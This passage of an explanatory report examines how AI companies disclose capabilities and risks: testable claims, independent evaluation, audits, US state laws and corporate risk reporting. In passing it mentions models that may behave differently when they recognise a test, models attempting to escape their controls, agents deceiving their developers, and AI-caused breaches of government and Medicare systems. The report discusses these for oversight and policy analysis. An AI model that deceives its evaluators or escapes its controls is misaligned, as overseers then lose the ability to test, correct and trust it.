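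Anthropic faced a similar complaint in Washington. At the White House meeting on 29 September, where the laboratories signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, Amodei did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once their reviews were complete.

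Companies have good reason to finish an investigation before describing it, since early accounts are often wrong. But this company could have told officials within a day that it was investigating. Officials who sign an agreement about self-policing would want to know that one of the companies was investigating itself. The timing also made the disclosure look calculated, and regulators were already unsure whether the companies often released bad news on Fridays and weekends deliberately or just out of inexperience.

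### What officials said and what they decided

| Event | What officials said | What they did | Did it change a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 launch, August 2025 | Fears of a runaway model "were wrong" | Kept to light regulation | No clear sign |
| Mythos, US | Officials were "spooked" | Warned the banks and intervened case by case | Yes, for the bank meeting |
| Mythos, UK | It might "crack the whole cyber risk world" | Tested it and told firms to improve their defences | Probably, though no new AI rules followed |
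| Warnings of September 2026 | Anything from a political ploy to a reason for "kill switch" laws | Agreed a voluntary accord; passed no new federal law by early December | Perhaps, together with the Hugging Face attack |
| Medicare breach | "Completely unacceptable" | Planned tighter rules in Australia | Yes, but because of an incident, not a claim |

The last column depends on what officials would have done otherwise, which is easiest to judge when they acted quickly and named their reason, as they did with the bank meeting. The September accord followed Amodei's essay by 17 days, but it also followed the hacking of Hugging Face and other disclosures, any of which might have been enough to prompt it. The accord supported embedded evaluators, one of Amodei's proposals, so the essay may have influenced its content even if the White House would have held the meeting anyway.

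Johnson's words that month were milder than his party's complaints about panic, but just as hard to turn into a prediction. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he told Fox Business "a little oversight, a little transparency" would help, then promised "steady hands" but no legislation. Politicians' remarks about AI companies can also commit them to nothing. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, told Curi that his party should make the industry's political money an election issue, which gives Democrats a reason to sound angry whatever they think of the risk. Bills and votes are better evidence of what lawmakers believe, but Congress had produced very few of either on the most serious warnings of 2026.

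## What makes a capability claim easier to believe or disprove?

Officials, investors and ordinary readers can rarely test an AI system, but they can notice whether a claim includes enough information for someone else to test it. Suppose a chief executive says, "Our next model can basically do the job of a junior accountant." This claim leaves out eight details that a tester would need.

| Detail | What the sentence leaves open |
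|---|---|
| Named model | "Next" could mean whichever model the company releases |
| Task | Junior accountants do many things, from chasing receipts to closing the monthly books |
| Success rate | "Basically" could mean half the time or nearly always |
| Failures | Whether the mistakes are obvious or easy to miss |
| Cost | Whether the model is cheaper than the accountant |
| Human help | Whether staff corrected the work or picked the best of many attempts |
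| Tester | Presumably the company itself |
| Refutation | No result would prove the claim wrong |

A testable version might read: "An accounting firm with no stake in our company tested the 1 March version of Model X on 200 month-end tasks drawn at random from its files. The model completed 120 of them without human help, in one attempt each and at an average cost of $4. Of the 80 failures, 31 looked finished but contained a wrong figure. We will withdraw the claim if the model completes fewer than 100 of another 200 such tasks."

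This version is less impressive than the original, but a customer can act on it, for example by having someone check every figure. The last sentence is the most useful to outsiders because it states what result would prove the company wrong. An honest company risks little by including it, because if the true success rate is 60 per cent, the chance of the model completing fewer than 100 of 200 tasks is less than 1 in 500.

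A capability claim that leaves out the cost may still be sound, but a count of successes means little without the number of attempts, as with the mathematics papers that OpenAI posted in October. Small tests also leave much uncertainty. In AISI's first tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

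A claim can include all eight details and still mislead if the company ran many tests and published only the best result. Suppose a new model is no better than its rival, and the company compares them on 20 tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a clear lead by luck. The chance of at least one such lead is 64 per cent. A company can avoid suspicion of this by naming its tests before it runs them.

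### Ways of checking

| Means | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Whether ordinary users get the promised results | It comes after people have acted on the claim, and safety filters may hide dangerous abilities |
| Independent evaluation before release | Whether an unreleased model can do tasks that the tester chose | The company controls the access and the time, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test |
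| System card | Which tests the developer reports, and the scores | The developer picks the tests and writes the account |
| Audit | Whether the developer followed its own rules | Weak rules are easy to follow, and the developer pays the auditor |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions | The formal statement may not match the claim in ordinary language |

Public access lets the most people check a claim, but it can give a wrong first impression, as it did with GPT-5, when a software fault made the answers worse on launch day. The public also can't use the models behind the most alarming claims. For those, independent evaluation is the best substitute, because someone other than the developer uses the model.

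Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a computer system once, that proves it can. If the model fails, a more skilful tester with better instructions or tools might still get it to succeed. Independent tests are therefore stronger evidence for a warning that a model has a dangerous ability than for a reassurance that it doesn't.

A detailed, honest system card can still leave out a test that the developer never thought of or preferred not to publish. An auditor with access to internal records could find a test the developer had withheld. Neither the card nor the auditor would help much if the developer had set its safety threshold too high.

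### Why a computer can check a proof but not a danger

About 45 per cent of OpenAI's October manuscripts, or roughly 325 papers, came with proof code in the language Lean. Every step of a Lean proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came before it, so a mathematician can run the check without trusting OpenAI or having access to its model.

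People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Lean proof would not establish it if the author had defined "prime" so loosely that every number qualified. But a reader can check the definitions without following the whole proof.

Companies can also provide evidence for part of a warning about danger. If a company says its model found a way to crash an operating system, anyone with the attack code can test it on a spare computer. A crash would prove that the attack works, whatever the company's motives, but not that the model wrote the code without help.

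The claim that a model is likely to cause a disaster is hard to check, because no fixed rules determine what attackers and defenders will do. The claim that a model is safe is just as hard to establish, because it covers everything the model might do. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it never tries to escape its controls. They can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If people used the model a million times a day, there could still be up to 3,000 attempts daily. Real users will also put the model in situations that the testers did not imagine.

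### What state laws require

Three US states have made some false claims about the dangers of AI illegal. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and must not mislead people about whether they follow it.

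The ban exempts statements made in good faith only if they were also "reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers added this exception when they amended the bill, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contain the same ban and exception in almost the same words. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

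| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois law differs from the others most in requiring audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that the other laws rely mainly on documents developers write about themselves. In Illinois, large developers will have to hire an auditor in which they have no financial interest and give it unredacted records. The auditor must assess compliance with the entire section of the law that includes the ban on misleading statements, so it could compare a company's public claims with its internal test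 results. Outsiders who suspect strategic ambiguity usually lack those results. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The public will learn much less from the incident reports, which go to state officials and are exempt from public-records laws. Everyone else will see only anonymous yearly summaries. The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, whose direct effects were minor, would probably not count unless the agent had deceived its developer in that way.

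### Would the laws reach a teaser or a leak?

The ban doesn't cover most teasers because they are not about catastrophic risk. All three laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

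The phrase "near the singularity" and the specific but false claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems both mention none of these. Only other laws, such as those protecting investors, could apply to statements like these.

Warnings and reassurances about a company's own models are more likely to fall under the ban. If a developer said that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon when its tests showed otherwise, a state could sue. The ban also covers warnings that exaggerate the danger. Anthropic's April warning about Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case because it was largely about people using the model to attack software, and the definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

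California's law probably covers Dario Amodei's statement that Anthropic had delayed a training run to improve security and alignment, because the statement concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk. If there had been no delay, the statement could have broken the law. The law probably doesn't cover Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, since the estimate concerned AI in general and he gave it as his own belief.

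A leak reaches the public through an employee or a stray document, so it is not obviously a statement by the developer. If the company secretly arranged it, the ban might apply, but the state would have to prove the arrangement. Anything a company says to confirm a leak is its own statement. The California and Illinois laws also protect some employees for reporting dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not for telling a journalist or posting on X.

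The laws give the public little information for checking a company's hints about a model it uses only internally. A developer has to publish a report on a model's risks only when it makes the model available to others, and not if it does so mainly to evaluate or develop the model. For models in internal use, large developers send state officials confidential summaries of their risk assessments, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn that a hint was empty or understated the danger, while the public still can't tell.

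Penalties are also low. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic sold shares. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a misleading statement, and only large developers can be fined for one. A damaging court case might worry a company more than the fine.

In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, LessWrong readers debated whether the law's ban on misleading statements would discourage developers from talking about catastrophic risk at all, since a company that stays silent can't make such a statement. One commenter thought the penalty would do more good than harm if the law also forced companies to say enough about the danger. It probably does when they release a model, but between releases, saying nothing is still the safest choice.

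### What companies disclose when they can choose

Companies that can choose what to disclose tend to say little about the worst risks. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined 539 annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They searched the documents for passages about AI, used a language model to match each passage to a list of 24 risks, and had people check the results.

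Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimated 62 per cent for the largest 1,000, with a margin from 54 to 70. Companies that acknowledged risks mostly chose familiar ones, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities or the pressure to race ahead of rivals, which a panel of 272 experts had judged among the most severe. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment.

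The study measures whether a company mentions a risk, not whether its claims are accurate or its precautions work. A company may manage a risk without discussing it in public, or mention one for show. The sample also dates from December 2025, before Anthropic listed its shares, and leaves out OpenAI and other private developers, which have talked far more about extinction. Still, most of the companies in the sample that build general-purpose AI did not mention misalignment, which is evidence against the idea that big companies generally advertise their technology by calling it dangerous.

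Compulsory reporting might fill some of these gaps. Saeri and colleagues cite research on a British rule that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers. AI reports may have a weaker effect, because the risk of misalignment is harder to measure than emissions. Saeri and colleagues recommend that all companies report on a standard set of risks, plus others that depend on their industry and role. Readers could then see what a company had left out.

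### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Companies may avoid publishing a range because they fear it makes them look unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether a range has that effect in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing an official figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a minimum and a maximum, and the rest saw it with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

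Trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The difference between the first two could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined four experiments, the range lowered trust in the people behind the number by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.21. The word "estimated" alone did not lower trust, but it also did not make readers notice any uncertainty.

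The result also held on the BBC's website, where readers saw different versions of an article on unemployment and 1,531 of them answered questions afterwards. Those who saw a range alongside the 3.9 per cent rate ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") thought the figure less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. In another experiment, people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted migration figures, but not how they responded to uncertainty in those figures.

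Forecasts might be different, because they can't be checked when they are made. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested current Covid-19 figures on 10,519 people in 12 countries, and both current and projected deaths on 2,309 people in the UK. Giving a numerical range again reduced trust in the number only slightly at most, and did not reduce trust in its source, even for projections. Expressing uncertainty without numbers could reduce both. They also describe an earlier study in which giving projected deaths as a range lowered people's general trust in scientists, so the evidence is mixed. According to a review, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, which would be a disadvantage for honest estimates of extinction risk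 because their ranges are very wide.

These experiments were about official statistics and health figures, whose sources have no product to sell. The BBC's readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7, whereas 45 per cent of Americans have no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. People who already distrust a speaker may take a range as an attempt to avoid blame, though they might also find it refreshing. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI company. The existing evidence gives companies little reason to think that a range such as "between 50 and 70 per cent of tasks" would reduce trust more than a vague hedge would.

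### Secrecy and advertising

Some secrecy protects the public from attackers. All three state laws allow developers to redact their published documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity, national security or trade secrets. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. In Illinois, the auditor can read that version. This is a reasonable compromise, although the public still has to trust the auditor, who can reveal only part of what the company showed them.

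Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy, because almost anything about a model could be useful to a rival. Describing each redaction helps readers judge the reason given for it. They can see why a company would remove the method of an attack for public safety, but they can reasonably ask what a competitor would do with a success rate removed as a trade secret.

Companies can also use testable claims as advertising. Anthropic's count of the working attacks that Mythos Preview had produced on Firefox was much more precise than "a step change" and probably better publicity. But a bank deciding how urgently to repair its systems needs to know whether the count is right, and can use it even if Anthropic published it to impress investors.

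Selective publication is harder to fix, because a company can make its model look better than it is using only true results. Outsiders could prevent this by deciding in advance which test results every developer must publish, whatever the scores. A company with a weak result would then have to report it or visibly leave it out.
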